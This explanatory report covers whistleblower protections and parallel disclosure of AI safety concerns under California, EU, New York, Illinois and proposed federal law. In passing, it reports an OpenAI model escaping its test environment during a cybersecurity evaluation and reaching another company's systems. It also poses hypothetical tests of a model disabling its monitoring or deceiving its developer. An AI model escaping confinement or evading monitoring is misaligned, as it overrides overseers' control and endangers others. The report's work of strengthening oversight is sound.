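# Parallel disclosure of AI safety concerns to regulators and independent third parties

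## What parallel disclosure means and where the idea came from

Parallel disclosure means reporting the same concern to two or more recipients at the same time, at least one of them outside the company the concern is about. In AI safety, the concern comes from an insider (a current or former employee, contractor or adviser) who knows something about an AI company that the public does not. The usual recipients are the company's board, a government regulator and an independent third party, which belongs to neither the company nor a government and can advise on a concern, examine it or pass it on. The idea took its present shape in June 2024, when thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous process for raising concerns with all three.

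Three months earlier, the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones had done something close to parallel disclosure. On 6 March 2024 he sent letters about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, to both Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). The tool sometimes added sexualised images of women to pictures for prompts as harmless as "car accident". Jones asked the board for an independent investigation, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He had already spent three months trying other routes. Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, which made the underlying model, and he did. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn, but deleted it at the demand of Microsoft's lawyers. He therefore approached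 recipients one after another at first, then two on the same day. The commission confirmed that it had his letter and declined to comment further, and Microsoft said it had recommended its internal channels.

Those channels are internal reporting, in which the insider tells a manager, a compliance office, a company hotline or the board, and nobody outside learns of the concern unless the company passes it on. Sequential disclosure means going to one recipient first and to the next only if the first does not act. Some whistleblower laws make protection depend on such a sequence. A. J. Brown, an Australian scholar of whistleblowing, described a three-tiered version in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. The law protects reports made internally or to a regulator, in either order, but protects a report to a union, a civil society group or a journalist only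 if the earlier report was not acted on or there was no safe way to make one. Under such a law, an insider could tell the board and the regulator together, but would normally have to wait before telling an independent third party.

Insiders who take their concerns to the press or the public usually can't share the convincing evidence, because it is confidential. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a warning on X in September 2026 and told the New York City Council a month later that AI companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). A writer at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no screenshots, emails or specific examples. Any insider who goes public faces the same complaint. A board or a regulator can examine the documents without competitors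 seeing them too.

Companies also report incidents directly to governments. California's September 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A bill in Congress, described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department. Both schemes depend on the company to recognise an event as reportable and describe it honestly, and if it does neither, the information has to come from an individual.

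### Why insiders matter

Outsiders see a small part of what AI companies know about their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Testing a model would not reveal some of the missing information. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in his *Written Testimony* (2024) that for long periods, vulnerabilities inside the company would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

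Other industries have relied on insiders for the same reason. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and judged whistleblower programmes a promising way to uncover breaches of AI rules. But these programmes can uncover breaches only where rules exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told TIME in 2024 that existing whistleblower protections did not fit because "this industry is not really regulated". Most such protections cover reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worried him and his colleagues was legal.

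Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy, which may create an obvious risk without breaking any law. California's SB 53 has since required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so ignoring the framework can now be unlawful there. Federal law has no equivalent. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) pointed to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argued that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

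### The Right to Warn letter

The request for a process that reaches several recipients comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024 by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024). Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking nearly $2 million in equity. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached him and later represented the group without charge, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

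Of the thirteen signers, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The six who stayed anonymous were the four then at OpenAI and two former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still at one of the two companies. In a statement that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, he said he had nothing in particular to warn about and wanted every frontier company held to a higher standard. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

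Thirteen people are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees thought. The pattern of names is more informative, since it fits the signers' statement that some of them feared retaliation. Signing an open letter is not always so risky. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed one in July 2026 about slowing automated AI development, but Anthropic's chief executive was among them.

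The signers of 2024 asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, and to take away no vested financial benefit because of such criticism;
- to facilitate "a verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators, and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise";
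- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may take such concerns to the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- to refrain from retaliating against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The case for reading parallel disclosure into the signers' request rests on the word "and". They used it to join the board, the regulators and the independent organisation when they asked for the anonymous process. They used "or" for the same bodies, plus the public, when they asked for a culture of open criticism. The natural inference is that an anonymous report should reach all three bodies, while an employee who speaks openly can choose. But "and" would also suit a system that lets the reporter pick one of three outlets, and the signers said nothing about timing.

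The legal scholar Kevin Frazier adopted the fuller interpretation in *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), an essay that mainly argued for a hotline. He pictured each recipient recording the disclosure and opening its own inquiry. If the process worked that way, one recipient could not end the matter by ignoring the disclosure, because two others would have the same record.

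The signers left much else in the principle to be worked out later. The word "verifiably" implies that employees should not have to take the company's word that it cannot identify them, but the signers proposed no way to verify this. They also did not name a suitable independent organisation, and by asking companies to "facilitate" the process, they gave the firms it would expose a large part in designing it. AIWI recounts that OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to the letter by citing, among other things, an anonymous "Integrity Line" that had been open to employees since that spring. Such a line is internal reporting, and however well it hides the caller, it does not by itself bring in a regulator or an outside expert.

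The signers accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they said, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public. Under the proposed process, concerns would go to the board, the regulator and the independent organisation in parallel, before going to anyone else. Companies could therefore limit public disclosure by creating the process.

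Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought this far too generous to staff. In a reply that thezvi also reproduced, he agreed with the spirit of the letter but objected that its policy would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He argued that leaks from frontier companies could be dangerous in themselves and would damage the trust that had let employees talk openly about AI risk for years. He thought a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. His description fits the situation in June 2024, when the process the signers wanted did not exist and the interim freedom to go public would have applied at once, better than it fits their intended arrangement, in which the public comes last. A harder problem is that the signers never said who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed". If each employee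 decides alone, much of Achiam's concern still applies.

### An invented example and its three recipients

In a hypothetical case, a safety evaluator works at a California AI company large enough to fall under all of SB 53's duties. Her team is testing whether a new model can evade its developer's control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it. A manager stops the test partway through. Some weeks later, the company releases the model with a published safety report stating that the test was completed. The evaluator knows that nobody did the remaining runs, but she doesn't know what they would have shown.

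Her concern is about both the danger and the statement in the safety report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model evading its developer's control, but only where there is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unfinished test does not establish that. The statement is the stronger ground, because SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The company may still have a defence, since the ban does not cover statements made reasonably and in good faith, and whoever wrote the report may not have known that the test had stopped.

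The state would not learn about any of this from the company's own incident reports. Nobody has been hurt and no model has escaped. Even if the model had tried to deceive its developer during the test, that would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, which excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it. If the evaluator chooses parallel disclosure, she sends the same account of the stopped test to the company's board, a regulator and an independent third party on the same day.

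The board can order the team to finish the test, correct the safety report or withdraw the model until the results are in, without waiting for proof that anyone broke the law. But it may not hear of the problem. According to thezvi's summary, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that the company gave him a formal warning for sharing a memo about weak security with its board, and later cited the memo as a reason for firing him.

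A regulator with the right legal powers can demand the test records, question the manager and seek a fine, which under SB 53 can reach $1 million for a violation. Those powers are incomplete in California. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and that the state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where no law was broken. The false statement therefore matters a great deal to the evaluator's case, because it gives the Attorney General a possible violation to pursue, which a risky but lawful decision to cut a test short might not.

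An independent third party with the right expertise can work out whether half a test supports what the safety report claims, and tell the evaluator, the regulator or the public what it concludes. It cannot order the company to do anything or obtain records that the company refuses to hand over. Outside groups already assess company policies in this way. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns and objected that its protections against retaliation may be voluntary rather than binding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades companies on whether they state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. In January 2026 it gave Anthropic full marks, OpenAI and Google seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI zero. Those judgements rest largely on what companies choose to disclose, whereas the evaluator would bring evidence that her employer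 has kept to itself.

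## Reporting a concern to a regulator

A regulator can act on a report regardless of who sent it. Whistleblower law determines whether the employer may punish the sender, and a report for which it forbids punishment is called a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on who made it, what it was about, how good the grounds for it were and who received it. An insider whose report doesn't qualify can still alert a regulator, but the company may be free to dismiss her for it. Parallel disclosure makes it harder to stay protected, because the law can protect a report to one recipient but not the same report to another.

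### California's two protections

Most frontier model developers are headquartered in California, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Employees there have two overlapping protections. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is the general whistleblower law and applies in every industry. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) added Section 1107.1, which applies only to frontier developers.

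| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees of a frontier developer | Any employee |
| About what | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | A breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |
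| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the reporter, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the reporter, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

The main novelty of section 1107.1 is that it lets employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. It applies only to covered employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI found this definition unclear. It could cover only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risk, or it could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A court may have to decide between these readings. Neither section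 covers contractors, although frontier companies often use them to test models. To be covered, a contractor would have to persuade a court that a long full-time engagement amounted to employment.

SB 53 also expanded what any employee can report under section 1102.5, without amending that section, by giving developers new legal duties. Reportable breaches now include a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to follow the company's own safety framework and a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. LawAI pointed out that employees could for the first time correct what their company says about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

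In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53, and only OpenAI as a large one, with revenue above $500 million. Newer and larger models have probably added companies to the list since. An employee may not know whether her employer has crossed the computing threshold. If so, section 1102.5 is the safer basis for reporting lawbreaking because it applies regardless of the size of any model, though only a company covered by SB 53 can violate SB 53 itself.

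A reporter can be honestly mistaken and still have "reasonable cause to believe." *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the similar standard of reasonable belief as what a reasonable person with the same expertise would believe in the same circumstances. An unsupported hunch does not meet the standard, even if it is sincere.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only good faith, meaning an honest belief. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but poorly supported concern may therefore use the process, but has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her.

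Under the internal process, the company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused. A report may therefore take three months to reach the board. An insider who wants the board and the Attorney General to know on the same day has to write to the directors herself. SB 53 does not list directors among the recipients of a protected disclosure, but they would presumably count as people with authority over her.

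Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 requires an employee to report internally first, so California law allows her to tell the company and a regulator at once. Her protection may depend on which regulator she chooses. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports and must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but section 1107.1 does not list it as a recipient. A covered employee who told that office about a lawful but dangerous practice might therefore have no protection, whereas the same report to the Attorney General would qualify. If she reported a breach of the law, section 1102.5 would cover a report to any government agency. Section 1107.1 also lists "a federal authority", but this is of limited help because LawAI found no federal body with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

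SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline and exempts their reports from the state's public records law, so competitors and journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports reviewed, which should give the first official indication of how many insiders report this way.

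### The evaluator and the engineer

The evaluator in the invented example of the stopped test is very likely a covered employee, even on a narrow reading of the term, because her job is to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

She could report a danger or a breach of the law. Since an unfinished test is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, she would do better to report the false statement in the safety report. She would keep her protection even if the company's good-faith defence later succeeded, as long as she reasonably believed there was a breach when she reported it.

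Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 both cover that report, but only section 1102.5, as quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explicitly applies whether or not disclosing the information is part of the employee's job. This matters for an evaluator, whose job is to report problems. Ganz and Koch warn that, without an explicit rule, employers can argue that she was only doing her job and made no protected disclosure.

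Suppose instead that the person who noticed was an engineer who maintains the company's computing clusters and has no role in managing risk. He saw in the job records that the test runs had stopped, and he too has read the safety report. Section 1107.1 does not protect him, but section 1102.5 does because he is an employee reporting a suspected breach of a state statute. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people who are not covered employees. He can report to the Attorney General on the same legal footing as the evaluator.

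His difficulty is meeting the standard of belief. The records show that the runs ended on one cluster, but the team might have finished them on another. A reasonable engineer would probably check before concluding that the safety report was false. He also has a weaker claim to use the anonymous internal process. SB 53 guarantees it only to covered employees, although LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report breaches of the law.

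The engineer's and the evaluator's protections would differ much more if the company had published nothing about the test. Stopping the test might then have been lawful, unless the company's safety framework required the company to finish it. The engineer would have no protection for warning the state about the danger, and the evaluator would be protected only if she could reasonably connect the stopped test to a catastrophic risk.

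### The dispute over the late amendments

An earlier version of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors of large developers, according to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress then opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. The final set of Assembly amendments dates from 5 September, according to a floor analysis for the California Legislature. The enacted text leaves out contractors and protects reports of dangers that break no law only when covered employees make them.

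In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported criticism that the late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of what happened at the end of the session. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describing the bill as a whole, recorded that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", for example by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

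Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text by arguing that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He also said the sponsors took companies' worry about trade secrets seriously. LawAI thought that limiting who can report dangers should also make reports better informed, because the people responsible for critical safety incidents are usually best placed to judge them.

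Protecting trade secrets does not justify much of the narrowing of who is protected. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, and a contractor's report to the Attorney General would expose no more than an employee's. The risk of unfair use is a better argument for it, but every reporter already needs reasonable cause. Leaving out contractors also deprives the state of reports from some of the people who test models professionally.

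Other parts of the law became broader as it developed. LawAI's earlier guide described a draft that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure, and let people report only one kind of breach, a false or misleading statement about managing critical risk. The enacted law covers any breach of SB 53's rules for developers. Because of the late changes, contractors and ordinary staff lost their right to report dangers that break no law, while those who remained covered can report more.

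Even for them, the threshold for danger is high. LawAI observed that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, and that a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate events might not meet the single-incident requirement. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some harms regardless of their size, such as those from a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out.

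### Proving retaliation

In California, an employee who has made a protected disclosure must first show that it was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

A disputed dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation,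 and that everyone still at the company will draw a lesson from it.

The timing fits her account, but it would look the same if an unrelated complaint had arrived in those weeks. Better evidence would include when the complaint came in, who made the decision and how the company had treated similar complaints. An employer normally holds this evidence, and a dismissed employee may see it only after she sues. A split burden of proof helps because once she has shown that her concerns contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove its own account.

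Under California's SB 497, a dismissal or other punishment within 90 days of a protected report also counts as retaliation unless the employer can rebut the presumption. Ganz and Koch recommend that other lawmakers follow this rule. It applies under section 1102.5, but section 1107.1 has no equivalent, which gives an insider another reason to report a breach of the law if she can identify one.

These rules help an employee only if her objection was a protected disclosure. Concern about a product's effect on children is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It would qualify under section 1102.5 only if the employee reasonably believed that the product would break a law and told someone with authority over her or over the problem. Many of the objections that safety staff raise are matters of judgement and do not involve a suspected breach of the law. A company in California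 can often punish staff for raising them without breaching either law.

Under section 1107.1, a court can award legal fees to an employee who wins and can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. It must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised SB 53 for providing no compensatory or punitive damages and no proper time limit for claims, and predicted long and expensive litigation. LawAI, however, expected a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages. Section 1107.1 does not mention damages but leaves remedies under other laws intact. An employee who reported a breach of the law can therefore also sue under section 1102.5, while one who reported only a danger has fewer remedies.

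The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer, while other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. The employee's losses may be far greater than the fine, because AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Courts can sometimes restore lost equity, but whistleblower statutes do not explicitly require them to. Many AI workers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa, so if they are dismissed, they may have to leave the country before a court hears their case.

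### The European Union

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. Insiders could use it before they had specific legal protection for doing so. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 EU law, to reports of breaches of the Act. Employees can enforce the Directive's protections from August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen's guide for lab staff. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from the same month.

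The Directive protects a wider group than California law does. Besides employees, it covers contractors, board members, volunteers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the reporter's actions. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. She may go to a public authority without telling the company first, so the Directive, like California law, permits her to inform both together. If she then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds, and she does not have to show first that her report contributed.

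Ganz and Koch note that the Directive also requires the authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. They argue that without such deadlines, potential whistleblowers tend to expect that nothing will happen, and they consider this expectation the main deterrent to reporting. SB 53 sets no similar deadline for the Attorney General, so an insider in California could receive monthly updates from the company she has accused but no response from the state.

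A report under Article 87 has to be about a breach of the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, also covers some dangers that involve no breach. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks from their models and has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Those risks include harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. The promise has no threshold of 50 casualties and is not limited to employees. But it is a commitment to a regulatory code, and probably gives a dismissed worker no right to sue. Meta did not sign and has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

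The enforceable protections apply to people whose contracts are under EU law. An insider in California could report to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but if her employer found out, she would probably have to rely on the Code's promise. American law might not help either, because "a federal authority" in section 1107.1 evidently means a US one, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept a foreign body as a "government or law enforcement agency" under section 1102.5. Reporting to a European regulator as well as the Attorney General could therefore expose her to legal risk that reporting to the Attorney General alone would not.

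### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, with faster incident reporting and more detailed safety frameworks. It helps insiders in New York mainly by creating new legal duties whose breach they can report. The state's general whistleblower law protects those who report, and it already covers dangers to public health and safety as well as breaches of the law. LawAI found that this general law also covers contractors, and that a significant risk to even one person can be enough. An employee of an AI company who sees a serious but lawful danger is therefore better protected in New York than in California, unless she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic.

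Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception, but Illinois is another. LawAI's guide to designing whistleblower laws describes an Illinois statute that protects any employee, in any industry, who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Good faith is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. An engineer in Illinois with no role in risk management could report a dangerous practice to the state without identifying a law that it broke, which the engineer in California cannot safely do.

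### The bills in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI insiders who report concerns. The closest Congress has come is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide if they reasonably believed what they reported. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

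Its central phrase is "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that the courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The danger must be serious, and the person reporting it must be able to say what it is. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) concluded that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably remain unprotected. SB 53 uses almost the same words but adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which it defines using casualty and damage thresholds.

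Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case shows how SB 53 differs from the federal standard. A company learns from internal tests that its new model can be manipulated into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to bypass, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Writing before SB 53 became law, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who told the government would have any recourse if the company fired her. California has since banned false statements about catastrophic risk, but the case could still fall outside SB 53 because the damage is far below $1 billion and a person would be directing the attacks. The danger would be substantial and specific enough to meet the federal standard.

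However, the bill has a drafting problem. It protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found no precedent for this wording in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They recommended deleting the phrase.

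They also objected that the bill covers only breaches of federal law. An employee who reported that her company had breached California's SB 53 would have no federal protection on that ground. The bill would cover the false safety report in the invented example only if the report also broke a federal law, such as one against deceiving consumers or investors, or if the evaluator could show a substantial and specific danger. People who test models for an outside evaluation organisation would also have no protection against the developer, since they are neither its employees nor its contractors.

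The bill offers stronger remedies than California law. A successful whistleblower could get her job back, along with double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. She would have at least six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, and the company could not use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court. The bill splits the burden of proof much as California law does. But Gitau and colleagues pointed out that it provides no fines for companies that retaliate and does not explicitly mention lost equity or visas.

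The bill has gained support but made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced in 2025 that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, still listed its May 2025 referral to that committee as the latest action when the page was updated in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which offered a better chance of a vote because Congress passes it every year.

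On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, based on the versions their committee had approved in June and the House had passed in July. Their announcement did not mention the whistleblower amendment. The negotiated text cannot protect anyone until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Other binding AI measures had fared badly that autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

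The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also contains whistleblower protections. It was still a draft when Sayidali and colleagues discussed it in August 2026. The bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override included SB 53's ban on false safety statements, many insiders in California could lose what is now their best claim to protection, that they are reporting a breach of the law. The new federal protections would then have to cover dangerous but lawful conduct well enough to make up for that loss.

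The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it has not passed Grassley's bill by then, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

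## Reporting a concern to an independent third party

Some independent third parties give expert advice on whether a concern is justified, and some represent the insider legally. Others examine the company from inside, and still others hold a report until a second insider makes a similar one. Telling any of them is often not a protected disclosure.

Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code lists an independent body among the recipients of a protected report. The EU's Code of Practice, as Kodama and Chen quote it, refers only to "competent authorities". If an insider sends the same account to the Attorney General and a nonprofit on the same day, the law therefore protects her report to the Attorney General but probably not the one to the nonprofit. If the company dismisses her, it can say it did so because she gave the nonprofit confidential information. It would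 have to prove this, but a signed confidentiality agreement and a copy of her email would help. Her risk depends largely on how much she has to reveal.

### Expert advice before a report

The hotline Kevin Frazier proposed in an MIT Technology Review essay would serve AI company employees who have a concern but are not yet sure it deserves a formal report. Universities and some large companies employ an ombudsperson for a similar purpose. The ombudsperson listens in confidence, explains the options and stays neutral between the employee and management. Telling an ombudsperson does not normally count as notifying the organisation, so nothing happens unless the employee takes the concern further. An ombudsperson employed by the company is not an independent third party, but an outside one who served staff at several AI companies could be.

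Many insiders seem to want this kind of help. AIWI founder Karl Koch described its survey of frontier company staff in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and none was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it. AIWI recruited them through its own network and a public call, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues.

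The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had faced the problem himself. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, thought its safety measures were ineffective and consulted friends who worked on AI safety. He then took his concerns to the board, and OpenAI removed him from the testing programme. When ChatGPT came out soon afterwards, he found that the company had better controls than it had been willing to tell him about. His friends could not have corrected him, because they had not seen those controls either. An outside adviser can often judge whether a practice would be dangerous, but not whether the company follows it.

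AIWI, then named OAISIS, launched an advice service called Third Opinion in December 2024. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, endorsed it in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). He thought it could help staff get independent guidance on whether their companies were acting in the public interest, as the companies claimed.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an insider can consult independent experts. She writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify her or her employer. She sends it over Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and receives login details. AIWI keeps no email address for her, so she has to log in to check for replies. AIWI's staff read the question and refine it with her, usually on an anonymous call. They then approach experts with no ties to her employer,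 including any she suggests. The experts must agree to keep the question confidential before they see it. AIWI passes on their answers, which can take several weeks, and relays any follow-up questions. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

Refining the question matters because a question without confidential details can easily be too vague to answer. In AIWI's example, an employee asks whether his lab should publish its model evaluations. After the call, he instead asks under which circumstances a lab should publish them and what other leading labs have done. He can compare the answers with what he knows about his employer without sharing that knowledge with anyone else.

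The evaluator in the invented example could ask how much of a loss-of-control test a team must finish before a safety report can fairly call it complete. If experts told her that teams often skip the last runs because they add little, she might decide to raise the matter only with her manager. If they told her that half a test supports no conclusion, she would have a better reason to go to the board and the Attorney General. She would have to word the question carefully, since few companies run such tests and a colleague who saw it might guess where it came from.

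The Right to Warn signers wanted an independent organisation that would receive the concern itself. Third Opinion does not fill that role, because AIWI will not take her evidence or forward her concern to a regulator. It is more useful in the weeks before parallel disclosure. Its founders acknowledged in the launch post, *Launching Third Opinion*, that a court could force them to hand over any conversation they had not yet deleted.

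AIWI's description of the service gives no usage figures, and a low number would be hard to interpret anyway. Koch thought that only a few thousand people worldwide were in a position to see the most serious problems, and that perhaps dozens would blow the whistle. Usage would also be low if companies handled concerns well themselves.

### Lawyers and support organisations

When someone asks a lawyer for legal advice, the conversation is privileged, so an employer generally cannot use a court to find out what they said. Conversations with AIWI are not privileged, so AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of seven whistleblower support organisations, tells people who want help choosing one not to describe their concern.

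Privilege makes a lawyer the safest first contact. The insider can explain the whole problem and learn which reports the law would protect before she makes any. Kodama and Chen advise lab staff to consult a lawyer even before they use the company's internal channels, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer a free consultation. Privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts, and giving a lawyer a copy of a company document does not make the document privileged.

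Early advice can also change how insiders word their reports and whom they report to first. Koch described a Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct internally and lost their job. The employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in some emails, which later helped them claim whistleblower protection, and Google eventually settled. Koch also warned that insiders who go public before they go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, may lose their right to a share of any penalty.

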